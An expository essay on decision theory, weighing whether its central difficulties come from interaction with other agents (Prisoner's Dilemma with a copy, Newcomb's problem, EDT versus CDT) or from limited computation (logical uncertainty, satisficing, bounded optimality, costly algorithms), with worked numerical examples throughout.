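# Is decision theory mainly about cooperation among agents or about limited cognition?

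## The question and the concepts behind it

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it has goals, several options and incomplete knowledge of where each option leads. Philosophers, economists, statisticians and computer scientists contribute to it, and since the 1940s most of them have started from the rule that an agent should weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability and take the option with the highest average. Researchers disagree about what makes it difficult to choose well once that rule is in place.

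In one, a stranger offers a ticket for 50 cents that pays $10 if the millionth decimal digit of pi is a 7. The offer lapses in ten seconds and the buyer has no computer. The definition of pi fixes the digit, so no physical fact is in doubt. The buyer may know the definition and lack only the time to do the calculation. Most people would treat the ten digits as equally likely, value the ticket at $1 and buy it. That reasoning looks sensible, but it breaks the ordinary rules of probability, which give probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what an agent knows and 0 to everything that contradicts it. For an agent who obeyed those rules, the ticket would be worth either $10 or nothing. Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms of 1954 gave decision theory much of its present form, raised the remote digit of pi as a difficulty for his own account, because a person who complied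 fully would have to compute the digit even if the computing cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking called the problem "entirely general", since it arises for logical consequences of every kind.

The other example is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game for two players who sit in separate rooms and play once. Each either cooperates or defects without learning what the other does. The payoffs, with the row player's first, are these:

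| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the other player is an exact copy of the chooser. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) makes this precise by giving both players identical source code. One argument favours defecting, because it scores one point more whatever the copy does (5 instead of 4, or 1 instead of 0). Another favours cooperating, because the copy will do whatever the chooser does, so the only possible results are 4 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect. The table takes only a few seconds to read, and more computing power would not settle which argument the chooser should follow.

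People who take the copy as their model case tend to think decision theory is difficult because of other agents, who may predict the chooser, resemble it or bargain with it. "Cooperation" is a loose name for this answer, which has to cover all strategic interaction, including threats and open conflict. People who start from the digit of pi think the difficulty comes from limited cognition. The chooser cannot work out everything that bears on the choice, and a theory that assumes it can gives it little help.

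The conventional boundary between decision theory and game theory is not very firm. Stockholm University's description of the field assigns the individual decision-maker to decision theory and the interaction of several decision-makers to game theory, which would place the game against a copy in game theory. But according to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a player in a game should maximise expected utility like anyone else, so games need no decision theory of their own. Other people's choices are then one more thing to be uncertain about. When the other player is a copy, the chooser's own act is also evidence about the other player's act, and decision theorists disagree about what to do with such evidence.

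### Expected utility, priors and policies

The expected utility of an option is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, works through the example of a person who wonders whether to live on a boat for a year. The boat has a 50% chance of being seaworthy. A year on a seaworthy boat is worth 200 units of utility to her, a year on a leaky one 20, and a year at home 100 either way. Sailing therefore has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, against 100 for home, and she should sail. In general, for an act A and possible states of the world S,

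EU(A) = Σ P(S) × U(outcome of A in S),

where the sum runs over all the states.

The 50% is a prior, which is a probability the agent holds before seeing some piece of evidence. Suppose a surveyor will inspect the boat, and good and bad reports are equally likely. A good report would raise the probability that the boat is seaworthy to 80%, and a bad one would lower it to 20%. Sailing would then be worth 164 after a good report and 56 after a bad one.

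She could also choose a policy before the report arrives. The essay *coherent care* defines policies as functions from observations to actions. With two possible reports and two possible actions, she has four policies. Judged from the prior, "sail only after a good report" has an expected utility of 132, "always sail" 110, "always stay" 100 and "sail only after a bad report" 78. The best policy matches what she would do if she waited for the report and then maximised expected utility. Choosing a policy in advance and choosing after the observation agree in this way in most ordinary problems. Updateless and functional decision theory, two proposals that tell agents to choose at the level of the policy or the decision procedure, are interesting because of the problems where the two methods disagree.

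This all assumes that the agent can fill in the table. Savage wanted the states and outcomes to include everything that might matter to the agent. Thoma concedes that by this standard her own table is "hopelessly underspecified", because it leaves out money, friends and the weather at home. The philosopher James Joyce allows an agent to solve a simplified problem as long as she has good reason to believe that the full problem has the same solution. Thoma raises the possibility that, when deliberation takes time and effort, an agent could reasonably settle for the simplified problem even if she is fairly sure that the full one has a different solution, because the simplified answer is close enough and takes less work to reach.

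An agent in that position is a bounded agent, one with limited time, memory or computing power. In 1955, Herbert Simon set economists the task of describing rational behaviour compatible with the information and "the computational capacities that are actually possessed by organisms" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*). The economist Barton Lipman proposed a more formal version, which Dai (2002) circulated to an online discussion group in *decision theory papers*. Lipman treats bounded rationality as a lack of logical omniscience, so an agent such as the buyer of the pi ticket may know some facts and still miss part of what follows from them.

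How much limited cognition matters depends partly on what the theory is used for. Thoma separates a normative use, in which expected utility is the standard for judging whether an act was rational, from an action-guiding use, in which the agent actually calculates with it. The same theory could be a good standard but a bad guide, for instance if people calculate poorly and do better with rules of thumb. An explanatory page on the forum LessWrong similarly describes expected utility as "usually intractable to directly calculate" but still invaluable as a concept. Someone who only wants a standard can therefore treat limited cognition as a practical nuisance, but someone who wants a method cannot.

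### Dominance and equilibrium

Some choices seem to need no probabilities. One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. Defecting dominates cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since it scores one point more in each column of the table.

Game theorists apply this reasoning to both players at once using the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing alone. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switched alone would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not, because a player who switched alone would rise from 4 to 5. The game has no other equilibrium, so two players who each reason by dominance get 1 each when they could have had 4 each. But a player facing an exact copy never switches alone, because the copy switches too, and MacDermott and colleagues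 point out that under some decision theories agents can escape Nash equilibria to their mutual benefit.

Dominance reasoning is also known to fail when the states depend on the act. A student might reason that she will either pass or fail tomorrow's exam, that studying is wasted effort in either case, and that she therefore should not study. But whether she passes depends partly on whether she studies. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives her a 90% chance of passing if she studies and 20% if she does not, and assigns the four outcomes utilities of 1 (study and pass), −8 (study and fail), 5 (pass without studying) and −2 (fail without studying). Studying then has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying −0.6, although not studying dominates.

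So dominance is safe only where the states are independent of the acts. Independence might mean that the act has no causal influence on the state, or it might be the stronger requirement that the act also gives no evidence about the state. The difference does not matter for the student, because studying both causes passing and indicates it. It does matter for a player facing a copy of herself, who meets only the first requirement because her act reveals the copy's act without influencing it.

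### Newcomb's problem

The standard case for examining this split is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor who has been right in 99% of earlier cases has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if the forecast was that the agent would take only that box. The agent knows all of this.

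| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) directs the agent to the act that would be the best news. It uses the probability of each state conditional on the act:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S).

Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there. If dollars measure utility, taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. So an EDT agent takes one box. With these prizes, taking one box has the higher expected value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

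Causal decision theory (CDT) directs the agent to the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. It comes in several formulations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets side by side. The philosopher David Lewis gave a compact one in 1981. Let each K be a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what it now does. Then

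EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(A and K).

CDT does not condition the probabilities of the hypotheses on the act. In Newcomb's problem, the two relevant hypotheses are that the opaque box is full whatever the agent does and that it is empty whatever the agent does. If q is the probability that it is full, taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of q or the predictor's record. MacDermott and colleagues use causal models to describe the difference between EDT and CDT. An EDT agent conditions on its act, as an observer would after learning of it. A CDT agent treats the act as an intervention from outside the model, which cuts the link between the act and whatever disposition the predictor detected.

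The same formulas apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the other player matches the chooser's act with probability p, an EDT agent values cooperating at 4p and defecting at 5 − 4p. It therefore cooperates whenever p exceeds 62.5%, so a partner who thinks along similar lines four times in five is enough, even if that partner is not an exact copy. A CDT agent defects at every value of p.

Philosophers have argued over Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years without agreeing. One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million and people who take both almost never do, which looks like a decisive reason to take one box if the aim is money. Two-boxers reply that the predictor gave the one-boxers better options, and that the one-boxers then chose the worse of those options. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* offers a comparison in their support. Business-class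 passengers are richer than economy passengers, but nobody concludes that a business-class ticket makes one rich.

Two-boxers also have an argument from advice. A friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well will urge taking both boxes, whether the opaque box is full or empty. An agent who can foresee the advice of a better-informed well-wisher seems to have no reason to act against it. In a related exercise in the textbook, the predictor threatens to reveal the contents of the opaque box unless the agent pays $100,000. EDT has the odd result that the agent pays to avoid free and relevant information. It does so because it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and people who take both usually have an empty opaque box. If the 99% accuracy carries over, the agent expects $890,000 from paying and $11,000 from looking.

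According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some causal theorists concede that an agent who expects to meet such predictors has good reason to cultivate a disposition to take one box, because the disposition causes the million to appear. But they maintain that taking one box is still irrational when the time comes to choose. Decision theorists are as sharply divided over this question about policies as over the original puzzle. They disagree about whether the combination is stable or whether the rationality of the disposition should carry over to the act.

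### Two checks

Thought experiments of this kind are rarely presented with an explanation of what makes them difficult. Two checks help to sort them and follow the dispute, though they are not part of the established literature. The solitude check is whether the difficulty would remain if there were no other agent. The free-computation check is whether it would remain if calculation used no time or other resources.

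The pi ticket is hard to value only because computation is limited. It would be just as hard to value if a vending machine sold it instead of a stranger, but with unlimited computation the buyer could work out the digit and know what the ticket is worth. In chess, the two sources of difficulty combine. There is no game without an opponent, but even against one, a player with unlimited computation could search the finite tree of positions and find a best move.

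EDT and CDT can clash even when nobody predicts the agent's choice, although Newcomb's problem looks like a case about another agent. The solitude check therefore casts doubt on the description in the essay *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, which calls both the predictor and the copy forms of "mind-reading". Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems* defines the class by a correlation between choice and outcome that does not run through the physical consequences of the act, and lists genes as a possible source alongside predictors and similar agents. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works out a genetic case based on a story that tobacco companies promoted in the 1950s, in which smoking does not cause cancer but a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Suppose smoking is worth 1 and cancer −10, and the probability of cancer is 80% given smoking and 20% given abstention. EDT's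 formula gives smoking −7 and abstaining −2, so an EDT agent abstains. A CDT agent smokes, because smoking adds 1 whether or not the gene is present, just as the second box adds $1,000 in Newcomb's problem.

How much the gene case shows is disputed. According to the tickle defence, an agent who notices her urge to smoke already has whatever evidence the act would give her that she carries the gene, so EDT, like CDT, lets her smoke. *coherent care* also objects that an agent who follows CDT, and knows it, expects to smoke whatever her genes are, so she has no reason to think that statistics about the general population apply to her. If these objections succeed, the clearest Newcomb-like cases are those with a predictor or a copy, which restores some support for the cooperation answer.

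The solitude check is easy to apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy, because removing the copy removes the dilemma. Free computation is less straightforward. Even unlimited computing power would not let the chooser run the shared source code, see what the copy will do and then respond, because the code is also the chooser's own. MacDermott and colleagues stipulate that the only way to determine what it does is to decide, so the calculation and the decision are the same event, and no result is available beforehand. The conflict between 4 each and one point more therefore remains however fast the chooser computes. The case does share one feature with the pi ticket, which is that the chooser, while deliberating, is uncertain about the output of an unfinished calculation. The ordinary rules of probability leave no room for this kind of uncertainty, called logical uncertainty.

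## 1944 to 2020: choosing well with limited computation

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out the modern form of expected utility theory in 1944, as groundwork for the study of games in their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. A player in rock-paper-scissors does best to choose at random, because an opponent can exploit any pattern. A player whose opponent randomises faces a lottery over wins, losses and draws, and to compare lotteries she needs numerical payoffs that make sense to average. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out the conditions under which such payoffs exist.

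The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives their conditions as three axioms about prospects, which are lists of consequences with a known probability for each. The ordering axiom requires that the agent can rank any two prospects and that her rankings never run in a circle. The Archimedean axiom requires that, when she ranks three prospects from best to worst, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the middle one. The independence axiom requires that mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. An agent who satisfies all three axioms ranks prospects by expected utility, as if she had given each consequence a number. These numbers come from the mixtures in the Archimedean axiom. If the best consequence has utility 1 and the worst 0, another consequence has utility 0.7 when she is indifferent between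 it and a 70% chance of the best with a 30% chance of the worst.

None of this describes how the agent arrives at her rankings. She must rank any two prospects, however long and complicated the lists are. According to the encyclopedia, this part of the ordering axiom is "more mathematical convenience than principle of rationality".

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as known and were concerned with games against other players. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) derived both probabilities and utilities from the preferences of a single person facing an uncertain world. Savage noted that this "person" could be a family, a corporation or a nation, but the theory still treats it as one chooser. That chooser faces uncertain events rather than an opponent who might predict its choices or bargain with it.

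In Savage's vocabulary, a world is whatever the person is concerned about, and a state is a description of it that leaves out nothing relevant. A carton of a dozen eggs, each either good or rotten, is a world with 2¹² = 4,096 states. If the person cares only about the one brown egg in the carton, she can use a smaller world with two states. "The brown egg is rotten" then stands for 2,048 states of the larger world, which differ only in the condition of the other eleven eggs. Savage thought that in principle it does no harm to use the larger of two worlds. But he found the largest world, the entire history of the universe, too vague to be usable, and he saw a practical advantage in "modest little worlds, tailored to particular contexts". Using a small world is safe only if the distinctions it leaves out don't affect the choice, and the person may have to think about the larger world to find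 that out.

Savage's theory requires a person to know the millionth digit of pi even in a small world that contains nothing else. Savage included the decimal expansion of pi among his examples of things a person might be uncertain about, but called it "a little anomalous" because she could in principle learn anything about pi by thinking hard enough. He added in a footnote that a person whose behaviour is logical "cannot be uncertain about decidable mathematical propositions". In 1967 he asked whether the theory could allow for the effort of thinking. He was inclined to believe that this would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

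### Weakening logical omniscience

Hacking took a more hopeful view in the same year. He argued that a formal theory could include mathematical uncertainty if it tied the rules of probability to what a person knows rather than to everything that follows from it. A proposition then stays possible for her until she works out that it is false. The buyer of the pi ticket can give each digit a probability of 10% without breaking any rule, and she revises these probabilities if she calculates the digit.

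The weaker rules also protect her less. Suppose she sets different prices for bets on two logically equivalent statements. Anyone who notices the equivalence can buy from her at the lower price, sell to her at the higher one and profit whether or not the statements are true. Her prices violate the ordinary rules from the start, but they violate Hacking's rules only once she notices the equivalence herself, which may be after she has lost the money.

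The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a different solution, proposed by the statistician I. J. Good. He imagined an accomplice who knows the digit and withholds enough information to keep the buyer uncertain about it. The buyer is then uncertain about what another person knows, which the ordinary rules allow. Although this formally turns a problem of limited cognition into a problem about another agent, the accomplice has no goals and makes no choices, and the buyer would still not know the digit without him. Good's device therefore gives little support to the view that decision theory is difficult because of other agents.

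Other writers keep the classical standard. The encyclopedia cites work by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane that measures how incoherent a person's probabilities are. In *Beliefs About the Unobserved*, de Canson (2020) defends logical omniscience against the complaint that it asks too much. She thinks the critics assume that beliefs are rational when having them leads to good results. She proposes instead that beliefs are rational when the believer's means of inquiry warrant them, and argues that the complaint is hard to state plausibly on that view. Her defense might save omniscience as a standard for judging beliefs, but it doesn't help a buyer decide in ten seconds.

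Even unlimited computation would not settle every question of logic, so full omniscience would remain out of reach. According to the encyclopedia, which cites Kevin Kelly and Oliver Schulte, an agent who is not already omniscient cannot in general follow the rule of rejecting any claim that contradicts her evidence, however much computation she has. Savage's footnote is consistent with this because it covers only "decidable" propositions, which are those that some procedure can settle, such as a claim about the buyer's digit of pi.

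### Satisficing and the cost of thinking

Simon was more interested in how a person reaches a decision. In 1955 he described a procedure, which he called satisficing. A person sets a standard for what is good enough, which Simon called the aspiration level, then examines options and takes the first that meets it. For example, a driver can take the first parking space she finds within five minutes' walk of her destination, without listing every space in town or estimating the probability that a better one is around the corner.

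Simon used chess to show why people need procedures like this. To calculate the best move exactly, a player would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Simon saw no reason to expect everyday problems to be easier than chess, where the rules are few and known. At first he kept expected utility as the ideal, and he described people who satisfice as lacking "the wits to maximize".

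Satisficing doesn't specify how to set the aspiration level. A driver looking for parking may circle for an hour if her standard is too high, or walk further than necessary if it is too low. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, acknowledge that researchers had calculated the best level for certain problems, but they object that Simon's work never produced a general account of how to design an agent with limited resources.

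Good kept the goal of maximising expected utility but took the effort of thinking into account. In 1952 he observed that the rules of rational behaviour take time and effort to apply. In 1971 he used the name "type II" rationality for "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs", as Russell and Subramanian quote him.

A small example shows how this works. Option A is worth 10 for certain. Option B is worth either 5 or 13, with equal chances. B has an expected value of 9, so an agent who has to act at once takes A and gets 10. If she could first find out what B is worth, she would take B when it was worth 13 and A otherwise, for an average of

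0.5 × 13 + 0.5 × 10 = 11.5.

Finding out is therefore worth 1.5 points, and she should do it only if it takes less than that off her payoff. If it takes off 1 point, she expects 10.5 overall. If it takes off 2, she expects 9.5 and would do better to take A straight away. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 10 who comes across A first also takes it, without finding out about B. When finding out would take off more than 1.5 points, the satisficer's choice follows Good's rule, though she needs no probabilities to make it. When it would take off only 1, she gets half a point less on average than if she had found out.

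The arithmetic is the same whether the agent learns B's value by hiring a surveyor or by doing a calculation, but the two cases differ in theory. If B's value depended on whether a distant digit of pi is odd, getting the figure of 1.5 would require giving each answer a 50% chance beforehand, which Savage's rules forbid and Hacking's allow. So anyone who wants to weigh the effort of calculation against its benefits, as Good did, also needs some account of logical uncertainty.

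### The regress objection and bounded optimality

Another difficulty with Good's rule is that the agent had to think to arrive at the figure of 1.5, and the more ways of thinking she has, the more she has to work out. Suppose she could also make a quick check of B that is right three times out of four. After a favourable result, B is worth 0.75 × 13 + 0.25 × 5 = 11, and after an unfavourable one she takes A. That averages 10.5, so the check is worth 0.5. If we deduct 0.2 for the effort of the check and 1.3 for the effort of the full calculation, the net gains are 0.3 and 0.2, so the check is better. If we deduct only 1 for the full calculation, its net gain rises to 0.5 and it is better than the check.

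To learn this she had to compare three procedures, which also took time. She would have to think about whether the comparison was worth making, and then about whether that thought was worth having. The regress objection is that an agent who has to justify every step of deliberation by further deliberation never gets started.

The objection also matters in practice. Russell and Subramanian discuss Good's example of a chess program, which has to decide which lines of play to examine before its time runs out. A program that was rational in Good's sense would examine exactly the lines that led it to the best move it could find within the limit. But picking out those lines may take a very large amount of computation, and is often harder than choosing a move in the first place. Good proposed a fairly simple rule for deciding what to examine, which was nearly practical but far from optimal. If each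 decision has to be justified separately, it is hard to see what could justify using such a rule.

Russell and Subramanian's reply is to evaluate the program that produces the decisions. They call an agent bounded optimal if no other program that its machine could run would do better in the environment it faces. In symbols, the best program is

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), for l in L(M),

where L(M) is the set of programs that machine M can run and V is the expected utility that results when M runs program l in environment E. The time that a program spends thinking lowers V only through its consequences, such as a missed deadline. No separate rule about how long to think is needed, because the stopping rule is part of the program.

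Suppose a machine will face the choice between A and B thousands of times, and finding out B's value always subtracts 2 from the machine's score. The best program takes A every time without looking. In about half of the cases B would have been worth 13, so the program often picks the worse option. Any program that looked would have done worse overall, so these choices do not count against it. No program could meet a standard that required the better option every time. Russell and Subramanian make the same criticism of perfect rationality, which requires the right act at every instant although choosing an act takes time. They also consider a program that is certain to reach the right answer eventually, which in chess might take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

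They show that, for a simple class of machines, a designer can construct bounded-optimal programs efficiently, and they illustrate the method with an automated mail-sorting facility. For harder cases, they define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program has this property if, once the problems are complex enough, it would do at least as well on a machine that is faster by some constant factor as any other program would do on the original machine.

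This answers the regress objection for a designer, who can search for a good program once, in advance, instead of repeating the search for every decision. The search may still be very hard, and the designer has to know what environment the program will face. The reply is less useful to a person in the middle of a choice. She can ask whether she has good habits of thought, but if she tries to calculate which habits would be optimal, the regress begins again. Like expected utility, bounded optimality therefore works better as a standard than as a method, but it is at least a standard that some program can meet.

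The shift from acts to programs resembles the causal theorists' concession that an agent can benefit from being disposed to take one box in Newcomb's problem. That disposition matters because another agent has detected it, whereas in Russell and Subramanian's argument the program matters because a machine with limited time has to use some rule, even if it is alone in the world. Russell and Subramanian point out that moral philosophers also moved from judging individual acts to judging general rules. The philosophers were responding to conflict between what is rational for individuals and what is rational for society, not to the difficulty of calculation.

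### Charging for computation

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, turned Good's idea into a general theory. The agent does not choose an act directly. She chooses an algorithm, which then chooses the act, and her utility depends on both the result and the algorithm's cost. In outline,

EU(M) = Σ P(s) × U(s, output of M in s, cost of M in s),

where M is the algorithm and the sum runs over the states s. The cost can stand for running time, memory, the length of the program or the difficulty of thinking of it.

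*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) gives the example of a bet on whether a long odd number is prime. A right answer pays $2, a wrong answer costs $1,000, and the player may decline to answer and collect $1. If computation is free, she should work out the answer however long the number is. Otherwise, she should decline if the calculation costs more than $1, which is the most she can gain by answering instead of declining. Most people would decline when the number is long, and it seems odd to call them irrational.

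However, for any particular number, some very fast program gives the right answer. If the number is prime, that program simply prints "prime" and stops. But the agent does not know which of the fast programs is right. Halpern and Pass handle this by allowing "impossible" states, in which a composite number counts as prime, or a program finishes sooner than it really does. The agent can then be uncertain about mathematics just as she is about the weather. But their approach gives her little guidance on what probabilities to assign to the impossible states, a question that research on logical induction began to address in 2016.

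Unlike the standard theory, the theory can put a value on help with a calculation. Suppose a safe contains a number that is worth $1,000,000 to the agent, and its combination is a string of 40 binary digits. Someone offers to tell her the first 20. On the standard analysis this is worthless, because it does not change the probabilities of the numbers that might be in the safe. But if she has time to try only 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, her chance of opening the safe without help is about one in a million, so the attempt is worth roughly $1. With the first 20 digits she can try every remaining combination, so the attempt is worth the full $1,000,000.

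Halpern and Pass also derive a familiar bias from the theory. An agent has to guess whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1, which are equally likely at the start. A right guess adds 1 to her utility. She can first read a series of signals, each of which is right more than half the time, but each one she reads lowers her utility a little. Halpern and Pass show that after a certain number of signals, reading another is not worthwhile. For instance, if each signal is right 70% of the time and reading it subtracts 0.02, an agent who fixes the number in advance should read five. She is then right 83.7% of the time if she goes by the majority. Two more signals would raise this to 87.4%, which adds 0.037 to her expected utility, but reading them would subtract 0.04. So she ignores the sixth signal and all later ones, even if they would all have pointed the other way. Psychologists have found that people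 give early evidence too much weight and sometimes stop listening once they are confident. On this account, that can be a sensible way to save attention.

The same reasoning can make two people disagree more after they are given the same evidence. Suppose they start with slightly different opinions, and the early evidence favours one side while the later evidence favours the other more strongly. The person who leaned towards the first side becomes confident enough to stop reading, while the other reads on and ends up with the opposite view.

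In psychology, Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed a similar programme called resource-rational analysis, which they set out at length in 2020. A researcher specifies the problem that a mental process solves, the operations available to the mind and the resources each operation uses, then derives the strategy that makes the best use of them. If people behave differently in experiments, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again. Lieder and Griffiths applied this to anchoring, the tendency of people who start from an arbitrary number to give estimates too close to it. In their model, a person adjusts the starting number in steps. Each step takes time and removes less error than the one before, so eventually another step isn't worth the time, and the person stops with some error remaining. The model predicts a larger bias when time is more valuable and when the starting number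 is further from the truth.

One objection to both programmes is that they can explain too much, because a researcher who is free to choose the costs can make almost any behaviour look optimal. Halpern and Pass concede that they could account for any strategy by assuming a high cost of switching to another. They reply that people do stay with strategies they know to be second best, because switching is a nuisance. That is plausible, but any particular explanation of this kind still needs independent evidence of the cost.

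Such models may also fail to describe how people decide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many economists are content to say that people behave as if they maximised utility under constraints, and so concede that people do not actually solve that problem. Simon wanted to know how people reach their decisions. An optimal stopping point in a model of signals or anchors does not answer his question without an account of how a person finds it.

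The regress objection applies here too. Halpern and Pass assume that the agent already has probabilities for how long each algorithm will take and how often it will be right. They acknowledge that working out these probabilities takes computation, as does working out utilities in any realistic case. They suggest extending the theory so that the algorithms compute both, but the agent would still have to choose among the extended algorithms.

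### Players who cannot count to the last round

Economists had meanwhile applied limits on computation to games, where they have effects that do not arise for a single agent. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) traces two lines of research. Abraham Neyman limited players' complexity in 1985, and Ariel Rubinstein counted complexity against players in 1986. Both modelled a player as a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states. In each round the machine makes the move assigned to its current state, observes the other player's move and goes to its next state.

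Neyman studied the Prisoner's Dilemma repeated for a number of rounds that both players know in advance. If the players have unlimited computation, constant defection is the only equilibrium outcome. Both defect in the last round because it is just a single game. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can change that, so they defect there too, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. In experiments, people often cooperate for most of the game and earn far more than players who follow this reasoning.

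Small machines can avoid the conclusion because of a fact about counting. Halpern and Pass use payoffs that differ a little from those in the earlier table. If both players cooperate, they get 3 each. If both defect, they get −3 each, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets −5. If both players use tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move, they cooperate throughout and earn 3 each per round.

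One of them now looks for something better. If she defects before the last round, she gains 2 immediately, but her partner defects in the next round and she gets at best −3 instead of 3. She cannot recover that loss of 6 in later rounds. She can profit only by cooperating until the last round and defecting then, when her partner has no time left to punish her. To do this, her machine has to distinguish the last round from all the earlier ones, but it receives the same input every round as long as her partner cooperates. In a game of 100 rounds, a machine with fewer than 100 states must return to an earlier state by round 100, and from then on it repeats the same cycle of moves. Its move in round 100 is therefore one it has already made, so if it cooperated in every earlier round, it cooperates in round 100 too. With a cap anywhere between 2 states (which tit for tat needs) and 99, neither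 player can do better against tit for tat than by playing tit for tat.

Neyman's theorem goes well beyond this. As Russell and Subramanian summarise it, an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists as long as the number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. Machines of that size can easily count to 100, but Halpern and Pass explain that the players in these equilibria don't exploit the last round because they begin with random-looking moves, and remembering those moves uses up their states. Halpern and Pass find these strategies too complicated to explain why ordinary people cooperate.

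They offer a simpler explanation, which replaces the cap with a penalty α for any machine that uses memory. Tit for tat avoids the penalty because in their model each machine receives the partner's last move as input and does not have to store it. Each round counts for δ times as much as the one before, where δ is between 0.5 and 1. Defecting in the last of N rounds is then worth 2δᴺ, which shrinks as the game gets longer. Tit for tat is an equilibrium if N is greater than 2 and α is at least 2δᴺ. With δ = 0.9, the penalty must be at least about 0.7 in a game of 10 rounds, but only about 0.01 in a game of 50. Randomising does not help a machine without memory, because it cannot save its defections for the last round. Any chance of defecting there comes with at least as great a chance of defecting too early.

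The result depends on strong assumptions. The players know how much using each machine lowers their payoff, and working out which machine is best does not lower it further. A player who can do that analysis evidently understands that the game has a last round, and only the machine she chooses to play for her cannot keep count. Using memory must also lower both players' payoffs. If it lowers only one player's, there is an equilibrium in which that player uses tit for tat and the other cooperates until the last round and then defects. Halpern and Pass suggest a test in which players see a counter of the remaining rounds. If people then cooperate less, they probably cooperated before partly because keeping count takes effort.

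The effect on cooperation also depends on what is penalized. Rubinstein penalized the number of states in a player's machine, in a game with no fixed last round. Tit for tat has two states, one more than a machine that always cooperates. Against tit for tat the simpler machine scores just as well, so a player who faces the penalty drops the state that punishes defection. Her partner can then defect freely, and cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. The same kind of limit can therefore support cooperation in one model and undermine it in another.

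A penalty for computation can even leave a game without any equilibrium. Halpern and Pass's version of rock-paper-scissors subtracts 1 from a player's payoff for using a fixed move and 2 for randomising. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed move does at least as well as randomising before the penalty and has a smaller penalty, so nobody randomises. But if both players use fixed moves, at least one can always do better by switching to another move.

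A single agent never does worse for having extra computing power that carries no penalty, because she can ignore it. Players in the repeated game can do worse, because they would stop cooperating if both could count the rounds to the end. This effect requires another agent, a limit on computation, and repeated play. Repetition matters because tit for tat works by threatening to defect in the next round. The players don't need to resemble or predict each other. Each picks the machine with the best consequences given the machine the other has picked, as CDT recommends.

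## 1969 to 2025: choosing when others resemble you or can read your program

Tit for tat does not help players who meet only once, so any reason to cooperate has to come from some other link between their choices. The players may think so much alike that each one's decision is a clue to the other's, or each may be able to read the procedure the other will follow. Philosophers took up the first case after Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969, and computer scientists have studied the second mainly since 2004.

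### Newcomb's problem in a prison cell

Nozick had noticed that Newcomb's problem resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), Lewis argued that the two problems differ only in unimportant details when the prisoners are similar.

In Lewis's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner may take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves the thousand. If both leave it, they get $1,000,000 each, and if both take it, they get $1,000 each. If only one takes it, that prisoner gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Taking the thousand is defecting because it adds $1,000 whatever the other prisoner does, but if both take it, both end up poorer than if both had left it.

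The sums are the same as in Newcomb's problem, and in both cases the chooser has no influence over the million. The only difference is that in Newcomb's problem the million depends on a forecast that the agent will leave the thousand, while in the prison it depends on the other prisoner leaving his.

To remove this difference, Lewis loosened the idea of a forecast. It need not come before the choice, because the agent can't influence it whenever it comes. Nobody even has to make it, as long as the million depends on the result of some process that would justify a forecast. He suggested that a good way to predict what the agent will do is to put a replica of her in a replica of her situation and watch. If the other prisoner is enough like her, he is such a replica, already in the right situation. Her million depends on what he does, so she faces Newcomb's problem.

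The other prisoner does not have to be a very good replica. With these sums, an EDT agent leaves the thousand as soon as the chance of a match exceeds 50.05%, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem. Lewis thought that people in real Prisoner's Dilemmas often resemble each other at least that closely. If so, Newcomb's problem is quite common, though many readers had dismissed it as science fiction.

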